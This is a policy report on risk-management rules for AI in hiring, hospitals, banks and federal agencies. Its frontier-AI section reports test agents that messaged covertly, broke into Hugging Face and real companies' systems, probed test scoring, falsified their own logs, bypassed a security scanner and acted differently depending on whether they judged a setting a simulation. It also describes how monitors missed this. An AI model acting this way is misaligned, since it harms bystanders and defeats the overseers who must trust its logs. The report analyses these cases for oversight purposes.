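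Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts that a firm may avoid looking for problems it would have to fix, whereas these firms did look but withheld the results.

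### A regulator that waited for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective".

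The department relied mainly on complaints and received few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence and the data. The department could have used its workbook for such investigations and consulted the city's technology office, but it did neither. Both reviews covered only companies that had published something, so they provide no evidence about those that had not.

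The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why it received so few complaints or to look for violators that nobody had complained about, citing limited resources and saying it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak because the department waited for complaints and received few of the calls. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that performs these bias audits, so they stand to gain from stricter enforcement, but their account largely matches DLA Piper's.

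Enforcement may now improve. In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale reported in *Don’t Try This in New York City* that the department had a new commissioner, a larger budget and more staff, and had made algorithmic decisions one of its priorities.

None of these studies measured whether hiring in New York became fairer. Wright and colleagues think the law's design makes this impossible to know, because nobody can count the employers that use such tools.

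### Hospitals that test their own models

Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals for a 2025 study in Health Affairs. According to the University of Minnesota, about 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, which estimate such things as a patient's risk of deteriorating or returning after discharge. Among hospitals using them, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on data from their own hospital or health system, and 44% had tested them for bias.

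Local testing matters because a model trained on one hospital's patients may work badly on another's. A hospital can do this testing without seeing inside the model. For example, it can record which patients a model flagged as likely to return within 30 days, wait a month and count how many did. A chatbot that answers questions about medicines would be harder to test, because someone with medical training would have to judge each answer.

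Hospitals with more money and expertise tended to test more. Healthcare Dive reports that local testing was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to health systems or had built their own models. Nong and colleagues saw signs of a "growing digital divide".

A government analysis of the same survey for 2024, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), found that 71% of hospitals using predictive AI had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier. The share that had done so for bias rose from 44% to 57%. Hospitals that belong to a larger system did far better than independent ones.

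| 2024 | Independent hospitals | Hospitals in a larger system |
|---|---|---|
| Used predictive AI | 37% | 86% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 41% | 76% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 31% | 62% |
| Monitored all or most models after introducing them | 38% | 62% |

The last three rows cover only hospitals that use predictive AI. Part of the gap may arise because the survey asked about tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a large system can test a model once and every hospital in it can answer yes. Patients at those hospitals still have an advantage, since an independent hospital has nobody to share the testing with.

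The supplier also seems to matter. Among hospitals that bought their electronic records system from the market leader, 80% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of the others. The leading vendor may make testing easier, or its customers may be larger and richer.

For bias, 21% of respondents did not know whether anyone had tested their hospital's models, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. Only half of hospitals answered the survey, and those that neglect their models may have been less likely to reply. The survey did not cover what the tests found, whether a hospital had stopped using a model as a result, or whether a faulty model had harmed a patient.

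In January 2026 the FDA, which regulates medical devices, reduced the amount of clinical software that needs its clearance. Its 2022 guidance had generally treated software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation, instead of several options, as a medical device. Under the revised guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules on such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the doctor can independently review the basis for it. The change applies to software for health professionals, not chatbots for patients. It leaves more of the checking to hospitals, and independent hospitals are the least likely to do it.

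### Banks and the models they buy

Banks use models to set loan terms, estimate losses and detect fraud. Regulators have issued guidance on some of these models since at least 1997, and in 2011 the Federal Reserve issued general guidance on managing "model risk". Three federal agencies replaced it in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The guidance describes fairly demanding internal checks. A bank should generally validate a model before first using it, by examining its design and comparing its predictions with what happened. It should then keep monitoring the model, because markets and customers change. The central idea is "effective challenge", which means that experts independent enough to be objective and senior enough to force changes look for the model's faults.

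Banks often buy models from other companies. Under the guidance, the same principles apply to these models, even if the seller withholds the code, data or methods. The bank or an outside party should validate the model, learn what it can about the model's design and the data behind it, and check its results. Like a hospital, a bank can do much of this without seeing inside the model, by comparing predictions with outcomes.

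Smaller companies in Europe often assume that a vendor's documents will cover their own duties, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* by Sharma, a consultant who has assessed about a dozen organisations. Sharma's clients are a small and unrepresentative sample, but Kellogg made a similar mistake with its peanut supplier.

Banks have a stronger incentive than most deployers to find faults in their models, because a model that underestimates bad loans loses them money. The guidance reflects this by defining model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". The incentive is weaker when the harm falls on customers, since a model that wrongly turned down creditworthy applicants might cost the bank very little.

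The 2026 revision states that it sets no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another of the agencies, withdrew the model-risk booklet in its handbook at the same time, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

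The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that builds a customer service assistant on a frontier model must rely on its general risk management instead. In Bennear's model, uncertainty about a risk is a reason to require planning, so novelty alone is a poor reason to leave these systems out. The agencies may also have thought that methods designed for numerical predictions would fit such systems badly.

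It is hard to say whether the guidance has prevented losses. The agencies based the revision on supervisory experience and comments from industry, and the document gives no figures on failures or losses. Examiners keep their findings about individual banks confidential, so outsiders cannot compare banks that validate their models well with those that do not.

### Federal agencies and "high-impact" AI

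The US government has also set rules for its own use of AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses, those that can seriously affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, a way to appeal and fail-safes that limit harm. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply or stop using any system that fell short.

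Some agencies reported that they had stopped using certain AI systems. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs withdrew four high-impact systems and filled in the compliance fields for all 90 that it had in use, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams.

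Other agencies missed the deadline. NASA had not completed an independent review of its only high-impact system. The State Department listed no appeal process for its two high-impact systems. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among the agencies that had published no update. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their identity against a database.

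An agency can also avoid the duties by deciding that a use is not high-impact. The EPA did this for a records system, and the Department of Energy did it for two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory. Those decisions may well be right, because an office assistant seldom decides anything about a member of the public. But the agencies were judging their own systems, much as New York employers decide whether Local Law 144 covers their tools.

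In April, the Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses of AI. By September, its inspector general had concluded that it needed better classifications for such uses and a board to govern AI, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). New York City's government has a similar problem. A state audit criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

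Inspectors general, who are independent watchdogs inside federal departments, can read internal records that outside researchers cannot. The inspector general for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reported in September 2026 that the agency had hundreds of uses of AI and in some cases had not yet assessed the risks, according to Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) adds that the IRS inconsistently tracked its checks on data quality for high-impact models.

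Agencies also lack skilled staff. Officials at five of them told GAO that their difficulties in buying AI included finding experts, testing early and continuing to evaluate a system afterwards. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* described workforce problems in the office that oversees responsible AI at the Department of Defense. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February. These are large organisations with their own lawyers and engineers, so a small hospital would probably find the same work harder.

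Even a complete inventory of AI systems may reveal little about the harm they cause. In February 2026 GAO found that Homeland Security's public AI inventory contained the required information. But the records give little detail about how well the immigration enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). A reader could not learn from the inventory how often a tool identifies the wrong person.

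## Incident reports from frontier AI companies

Frontier developers are better placed than a hospital to manage a model's risks, because they can examine how it works and are usually its first deployers. Risk-management plans should therefore be most likely to work at these companies, but several disclosed serious failures in 2026.

### What the developers' plans contain

Frontier developers began to publish safety frameworks in 2023, at first as voluntary commitments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had proposed the idea. According to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had a framework by December 2025.

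Most of the frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are abilities that would call for stronger protection if a model gained them. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological risk, for example, is the ability to meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological threat. The company tests the model to see whether it is near a threshold and, if so, has to add safeguards against theft of the model and misuse by customers.

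| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Protection of the model against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping a release | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping development | 8 |
| A commitment to test for the model's full abilities | 7 |

A threshold works somewhat like a critical limit in a HACCP plan, but while a cook can check the temperature of chicken with a thermometer, someone has to judge whether a model's help to a would-be terrorist is "meaningful". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

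Most hazards on the companies' lists were things people might do with a model, such as making weapons or hacking. Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI also listed misalignment or loss of control, where the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. In December 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a separate category for this. OpenAI added loss of control in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California's and the EU's rules. It published the framework in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's worst incident.

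The frameworks also focused on release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that there appeared to be no governance of internal deployment. They warned that companies might use their most advanced models only in-house, possibly for as long as those models were in service, and recommended that the frameworks explicitly cover internal use.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

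In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack by running tens of thousands of agents, which are AI systems that work through a long task with little supervision. A mistake in the test made some tasks impossible to complete as intended. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. They took part even though they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks.

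OpenAI had some warning before the attack. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the internal service through which the models exchanged messages became unstable and stopped on July 4. OpenAI began to treat this as a security incident the next day, but the first test runs that led to the attack started on July 7. The attack began on July 11 and died down on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons METR could not determine. OpenAI disclosed it publicly on July 21.

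The model most involved was one that OpenAI never planned to release, so no customer could have had a plan for it.

OpenAI's framework did not put the models that broke into Hugging Face in July in its highest risk category, "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the first model the company rated Critical for hacking was Astra, in September. A Critical model needs full safeguards during development, while a model at the lower "High" level needs security controls during development and full safeguards only before release. The threshold for Critical may have been too high, but I think the larger problem is that a capability threshold measures only what a model can do. The harm in July also depended on what the models were inclined to do and on how well OpenAI had contained them.

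The framework calls for tests of hacking ability, so this accident resulted from the company's own safety work. In August OpenAI admitted that the framework was outdated and said the company was rewriting it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Claude models in real companies' systems

Anthropic looked for similar cases only after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company began to review its test records on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By July 24 it had identified three cases in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had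 detected anything.

The review missed some records. In August, collecting material for an outside investigation by METR led Anthropic to find a fourth case, from January, before the investigation had started. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

All four cases happened in test environments that an outside company, Irregular, had built. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Another, Mythos 5, published malicious software on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. A third stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic re-ran parts of that test, the model usually carried on, so it may have stopped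 the first time by chance.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September it withdrew that judgement. Its researchers had replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model kept going until the evidence was unambiguous. The company now thinks its models reasoned in a biased way about whether they were in a simulation and pursued their tasks recklessly. It also admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

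Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction. But its first account was more favourable to its product, and a regulator relying on that account would have concluded that the main remedy was to seal the test environment better.

Anthropic had already been working to improve its security. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that from April the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms. The company says this work overlooked testing, especially testing by outside firms. The fertiliser company in West, Texas, made a similar mistake when it planned for ammonia but not for the chemical that exploded, although Anthropic had far more expertise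 and no misleading regulator's list to rely on.

Anthropic has since added a monitor that can block an agent's action as soon as the agent tries to leave a test environment. It now asks outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed and that the task is possible, to tell the model plainly what is off limits, and to watch the test while it runs.

Government testers can have the same problem. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during tests in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A certifier would have to run tests like these before approving a model, so certification would carry some of this risk.

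### What a customer could have done

Meta and Google have had similar incidents. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. Four leading developers have now had such incidents, so it is hard to blame one badly run company.

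No customer's risk management plan could have prevented any of these incidents, because the developer or its contractor was testing the models at the time and the victims were bystanders. A hospital could be attacked in the same way by a model it never bought.

In Anthropic's first three cases, Claude got into the systems by simple means, such as weak passwords, so ordinary computer security might have kept it out. Every organisation therefore has a reason to protect its systems, whether or not it uses AI.

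Customers are safer in one respect, because the released Fable 5 model has filters against hacking, which Anthropic switched off in the tests to measure the models' full ability. Anthropic later found that the Fable 5 filters would have blocked the three main incidents. But one of its newer monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for sabotage after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it also classified the situation as a simulation, based on the model's reasoning. A hospital that relies on a second AI system to check the first could have the same problem.

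### Stopping work, and starting again

OpenAI has stopped work several times since July. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that in August the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release and held back its largest planned run. On September 20, an agent in training got through a gap in its isolation and sent questions to a chatbot on the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

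Later that month OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the company's own researchers had raised concerns about the model, which had become more persistent at finishing its tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because the company had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

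This is the best evidence here that a developer's own process can stop a release. The decision had a commercial cost, since it came just before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers. But it also came a day before a White House meeting with AI executives and two months after the break-in, when OpenAI had strong reasons to look careful. It therefore doesn't show what the company would do without outside scrutiny.

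On November 18 the company set out its current rules in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now passes through three stages, and before it moves from one to the next, a safety review has to cover both the model and its safeguards:

- In research, the model trains without an internet connection and OpenAI monitors everything it does.
- In internal deployment, staff use it for real work. It can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code, so OpenAI first tests its behaviour and how easy it is to monitor.
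- In external deployment, customers use it. For its most capable models, OpenAI adds testing by outsiders before release.

OpenAI can now also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is an improvement if the two-and-a-half-hour delay on September 20 came from carrying out the order, but it would do little if staff spent most of that time deciding whether to give it.

The middle stage, when a company's staff use a model before its release, deserves more attention from lawmakers. OpenAI described one such model that bypassed a security scanner and wrote in its recorded reasoning that it intended to do so. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but together they led to a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its monitoring to examine whole sequences of actions.

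In all these reviews, the company is still judging its own product. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* suggests that continuing any frontier training run of this kind should require structured safety documents. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in the nuclear and aviation industries, but OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

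The Hugging Face case also tested what outside investigators can do when a company invites them. Two METR staff and a researcher from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI and received more than 1,000 full records of agents' work. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could cover and could redact anything not already public. The investigators' remit did not include OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it. METR also disclosed that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting choices, though it stands by its findings.

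Such candour is unusual. The conflict of interest is a milder version of the one in the Gujarat trial, with access as the reward instead of a fee.

The records also had a weakness, because agents had looked for ways to falsify the logs of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. An AI inspector has to consider whether the system under inspection falsified its logs, just as an inspector at a meat plant has to consider whether staff made up the temperature readings.

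METR has since called for fuller investigations of the causes of such incidents, including whether a developer's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, these investigations could take weeks or months. Anthropic's agreement with METR partly meets this call by covering records from outside the period of the incidents and letting employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

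OpenAI has since brought in outside assessors for work beyond a single incident. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four of them: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. OpenAI's rules require disclosure of conflicts of interest and set cooling-off periods, a kind of safeguard that EPA proposes to drop for chemical plants' auditors.

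These assessors have less power than bank examiners. A bank cannot choose its examiner, and the examiner's agency can order the bank to change. The AI assessors work by agreement with the companies, and their main power is to publish their findings.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state argues that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A successful case would give every developer a stronger reason to contain its models. It could also make companies less willing to search their records as thoroughly as Anthropic did, or to publish what they find, the same problem New York's employers had with their bias audits.

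### What tests can tell a buyer

Models increasingly raise the possibility that they are being evaluated, which affects testing by developers, certifiers and hospitals. When Anthropic put two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the models took harmful actions only after stating that the setting was a simulation. The company is therefore cautious about how far the results apply to real systems. A model might also behave better when it suspects a test, which would make its results look too good. In either case, a certifier's results are a less reliable guide to how the model will behave in a hospital. The hospital's own monitoring has an advantage because it covers the situations that matter, though even there a model might mistake a real patient for a test.

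Deployers would also struggle to detect rare behaviour. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 test runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester who ran 1,000 trials would have about a 4% chance of seeing any break-ins. The rate will differ between settings, since these break-ins depended on an open connection, but few deployers could run enough trials to find a fault this uncommon.

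More frequent faults are easier to compare. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time.

A deployer can use figures like these without access to the developer. All three models came from the same company, so the figures suggest that a deployer should compare individual models rather than trust a brand. But Anthropic was testing its own products, and it says that uncertainty about its set-up makes the results hard to interpret. The figures also don't measure medical accuracy, so a model that did well in this simulation may still give the wrong dose. Anthropic chose a situation that tempts a model to misbehave, so the rates in everyday use are probably much lower. Checking such figures before buying is one of the cheapest precautions available to a hospital with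 a small budget and no AI specialists.

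## Which findings carry over to frontier AI

Most of the evidence that planning rules reduce harm comes from factories, such as plants under state pollution-planning laws and juice processors. A hospital that rents a language model knows less about what it is using than those firms did. The supplier's mistakes also affect all its customers, and the technology changes faster. How much these differences matter depends on the risk.

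### Who knows the process

Coglianese and Lazer's case for planning rules relies on a firm's knowledge of its own operations, but a hospital using an AI model knows little about the model itself. According to *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025), a buyer often has only the provider's documents and public benchmarks (standard tests) to judge a model by.

Those documents leave out a good deal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 developers scores out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be because the index revised its questions and added companies that disclosed very little, but some developers had also stopped publishing information they used to publish.

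No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model might do well on a medical exam because it had already seen the questions, and a hospital buying it could not tell. Buyers can look for a more transparent supplier, since companies that sell mainly to businesses scored higher on transparency and IBM scored 95. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which build frontier models, scored in the middle.

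Many hospitals will buy from a software company that has built its product on someone else's model. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) points out that these sellers may not understand how their product works. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that companies in the chain tend not to share what they know about risks, probably for commercial reasons, so the user may never hear of those risks.

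*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that developers, too, cannot fully foresee risks that arise only when someone connects a model to particular tools in a particular workplace. The evidence from factories therefore carries over to hazards in how a hospital uses a model, but not to hazards inside the model. It carries over only partly to developers, who know far more about their models than anyone else but were also surprised by the break-ins of 2026.

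### What anyone can measure

Planning rules are meant for industries where a government cannot easily measure harm. But researchers needed something to count, such as pounds of chemicals or cases of illness, to show that the rules worked. A hospital can count the wrong doses its pharmacists catch, so the evidence carries over to common errors, but most of it does not carry over to catastrophes.

The aviation and nuclear industries also can't measure the risk of catastrophes by counting them, so they set numerical limits and engineers estimate whether a design meets them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives two examples. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly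 acceptable.

Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, which don't account for how likely anyone is to misuse a model or how much damage would follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes a lack of evidence on how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging risks.

Some developers also judge a new model by the risk it adds to a baseline, which may be their own previous model or a competitor's. Small increases can then add up unnoticed. If each of ten successive models is 5% riskier than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but the tenth is 63% riskier than the model the developer started from.

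### Who pays for a failure

Responsible Care seems to have reduced chemical accidents, which are costly to the firm, but not pollution. Similarly, a hospital bears some of the harm from a model's dosing error, through lawsuits, extra treatment and lost trust, but almost none if the same model helps a stranger attack a power grid.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The experts judged AI users and the wider public to be the most exposed, and developers only moderately exposed.

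The gap between the damage a firm could cause and the loss it would bear is greatest for the largest harms. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the firm cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $1 million. If it considered only its own money, it would spend at most $1 million on prevention.

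Nuclear power has the same problem. US law caps what the industry must pay after an accident at the insurance available to it, but this doesn't limit the damage. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a similar cap to reward AI developers who get a federal body to certify their safety practices. This could encourage developers to seek certification without requiring it, but it would also reduce what they stand to lose from a disaster.

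So the favourable evidence carries over to harms that cost the planning firm money. Responsible Care's record on pollution is the better guide to harms that fall on people outside the firm.

### One defect in every hospital

When one meat plant's plan fails, the plant down the road is unaffected. Hospitals that rent the same model do not have this protection.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure this year, and their failures are independent. About ten will fail, and almost certainly no more than 20 or so. If all 1,000 instead use one model, which has a 1% chance each year of a defect that makes every hospital fail, the average is still ten failures a year. But in 99 years out of 100 no hospital fails, and in the other year all 1,000 do.

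The second situation is worse if the harm grows faster than the number of failures. Ten hospitals in trouble can send patients to their neighbours, but not if the neighbours have the same problem. Plans also help less in the second situation. In the first, plans that halved each hospital's risk would cut the failures to about five a year. In the second, no hospital's plan changes the chance that the model is defective, so a plan helps only if it stops the defect's effects on site. Regulators also learn less, because a long period without failures is weak evidence that hospitals sharing a model are managing it well.

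Real cases fall between these extremes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a formula that covers them. If N actors each behave with variance σ², and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks as N grows, but the second stays the same. For the 1,000 hospitals, the average number of failures is ten whatever the correlation. The standard deviation is about three failures with no correlation and about 32 with a correlation of only 0.1, so years with dozens of failures become quite likely.

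Ross and colleagues tested the idea on AI traders. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. The models departed from the sensible trade in similar ways, and more capable models were more alike. In a simulated market, AI traders with accurate information kept prices closer to the true value. When all of them read the same misleading commentary, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Whether this happens outside a simulated market is an open question.

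Buying models from different developers only partly protects a deployer against shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models graded other models' answers, graders from different providers were about as correlated as graders from the same provider. A hospital that buys a second company's model to check its first may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

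*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that people worry too much about shared algorithms. It mainly discusses hiring. If every employer uses the same software, the number of jobs stays the same, so the software affects who gets hired more than how many people get hired. That argument does not extend to medicine, where the number of wrong doses is not fixed. The paper also points out that bias may be easier to find and remove when it comes from a single algorithm. That point applies to medicine too, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers can repair a defect for all 1,000 hospitals at once.

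But somebody has to find the defect. Suppose 50 deployers each have an independent 2% chance of spotting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. The other deployers benefit only if a finder reports it. If each finder had a 50% chance of reporting it, the chance that the others heard about it would fall to about 40%, and if each had a 10% chance, to about 10%. These figures assume that deployers look in different places. If all 50 ran the same standard test, they would find or miss the defect together, and the chance that any of them found it would drop towards 2%.

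Deployers have reasons to keep quiet about flaws they find, as some New York employers did about unflattering bias audits. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends reporting critical flaws, including near misses, that would seriously affect other deployers. A legal duty to report them would do more good than the same effort spent on longer risk-management plans, because one report can protect every user of the model.

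The studies of separate factories do not cover failures like these, so their evidence does not carry over on this condition. The closest precedent is the Boeing 737 MAX, where the same software put every aircraft of that type at risk.

### How long a plan stays valid

Chemical plants must review their plans every five years and meat plants every year, which suits equipment that changes slowly. Coglianese and Crum see AI's rapid change as a reason to prefer planning rules, since a firm can rewrite its plan faster than a government can rewrite a regulation. They are right, provided the firm knows that something has changed.

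A chemical plant assesses a change to its process before making it, but a hospital may find out only afterwards, if at all, that the developer has replaced the model behind its chatbot. The hospital's risk management plan may then rest on tests of a model it no longer uses. A contract that guarantees advance notice and keeps the old version available for a time would help.

Some safeguards also hold up better than others when the model changes. If a pharmacist reads every answer about dosage, a new model makes little difference. But a hospital whose pharmacists read only one answer in 20, because the old model made few mistakes, has to measure the error rate again whenever the model changes. The older evidence carries over in part, and it applies more fully to plans that do not depend on how well a particular model performs.

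### Whether inspectors can judge the plan

The evidence on inspection carries over well to frontier AI, but it is not encouraging. GAO found that meat inspectors lacked the expertise to judge the science in the plans. AI inspectors face a further difficulty because, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, there is no stable scientific consensus about the technology.

Parts of a hospital's plan are still fairly easy to check. An inspector who knows little about language models can find out whether a pharmacist really reads the model's answers, and RAND's study of California workplaces suggests that such checks on practice do more good than checks that a document exists. The difficulty is that there are many deployers to inspect. There are few developers, but their plans raise questions that even experts cannot settle. ARI thinks a government could keep enough expertise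 to examine developers in depth, but probably not enough staff to examine all of them continuously as their number and the range of risks grow.

### Who can act on which risk

Sorting risks by who can act on them gives a clearer answer than asking whether deployers in general can manage AI. In the table, "weights" are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

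| Risk | Who can act on it most effectively | What the other side can do |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse in a given setting, such as staff entering patient records they should not | Deployer | The developer can filter requests and close accounts |
| Poor fit to a task | Deployer, by testing on its own cases | The developer can publish known limits |
| Weak human oversight | Deployer | The developer can provide logs and ways to stop the system |
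| Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking | Developer | The deployer can limit which tools and data the model reaches |
| Hidden model behaviour | Developer | The deployer can catch some effects and report them |
| Stolen weights | Developer | Almost nothing |
| Internal deployment | Developer | Nothing, if the deployer is another organisation |

Kierans and colleagues illustrate the division with hiring software. The software is risky because of its use, but the underlying model may become dangerous during training, before anyone deploys it. They also note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that other people cause if the operators' security was inadequate. Under the same principle, an AI developer would be liable for harm that thieves caused with model weights it had failed to protect.

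*Regulating AI Agents* gives a practical reason to handle some risks in the model itself. A developer needs to limit a model's tendency to reproduce sensitive training data only once, whereas deployers would each have to build much the same safeguard. Saeri and colleagues go further for the most severe harms, arguing that action by deployers or users would come too late or be too small in scale. Their panel gave developers of general-purpose models, along with governments and standards bodies, high responsibility for nearly all of the 24 risks. These ratings are expert opinion, not measurements of who can prevent each risk.

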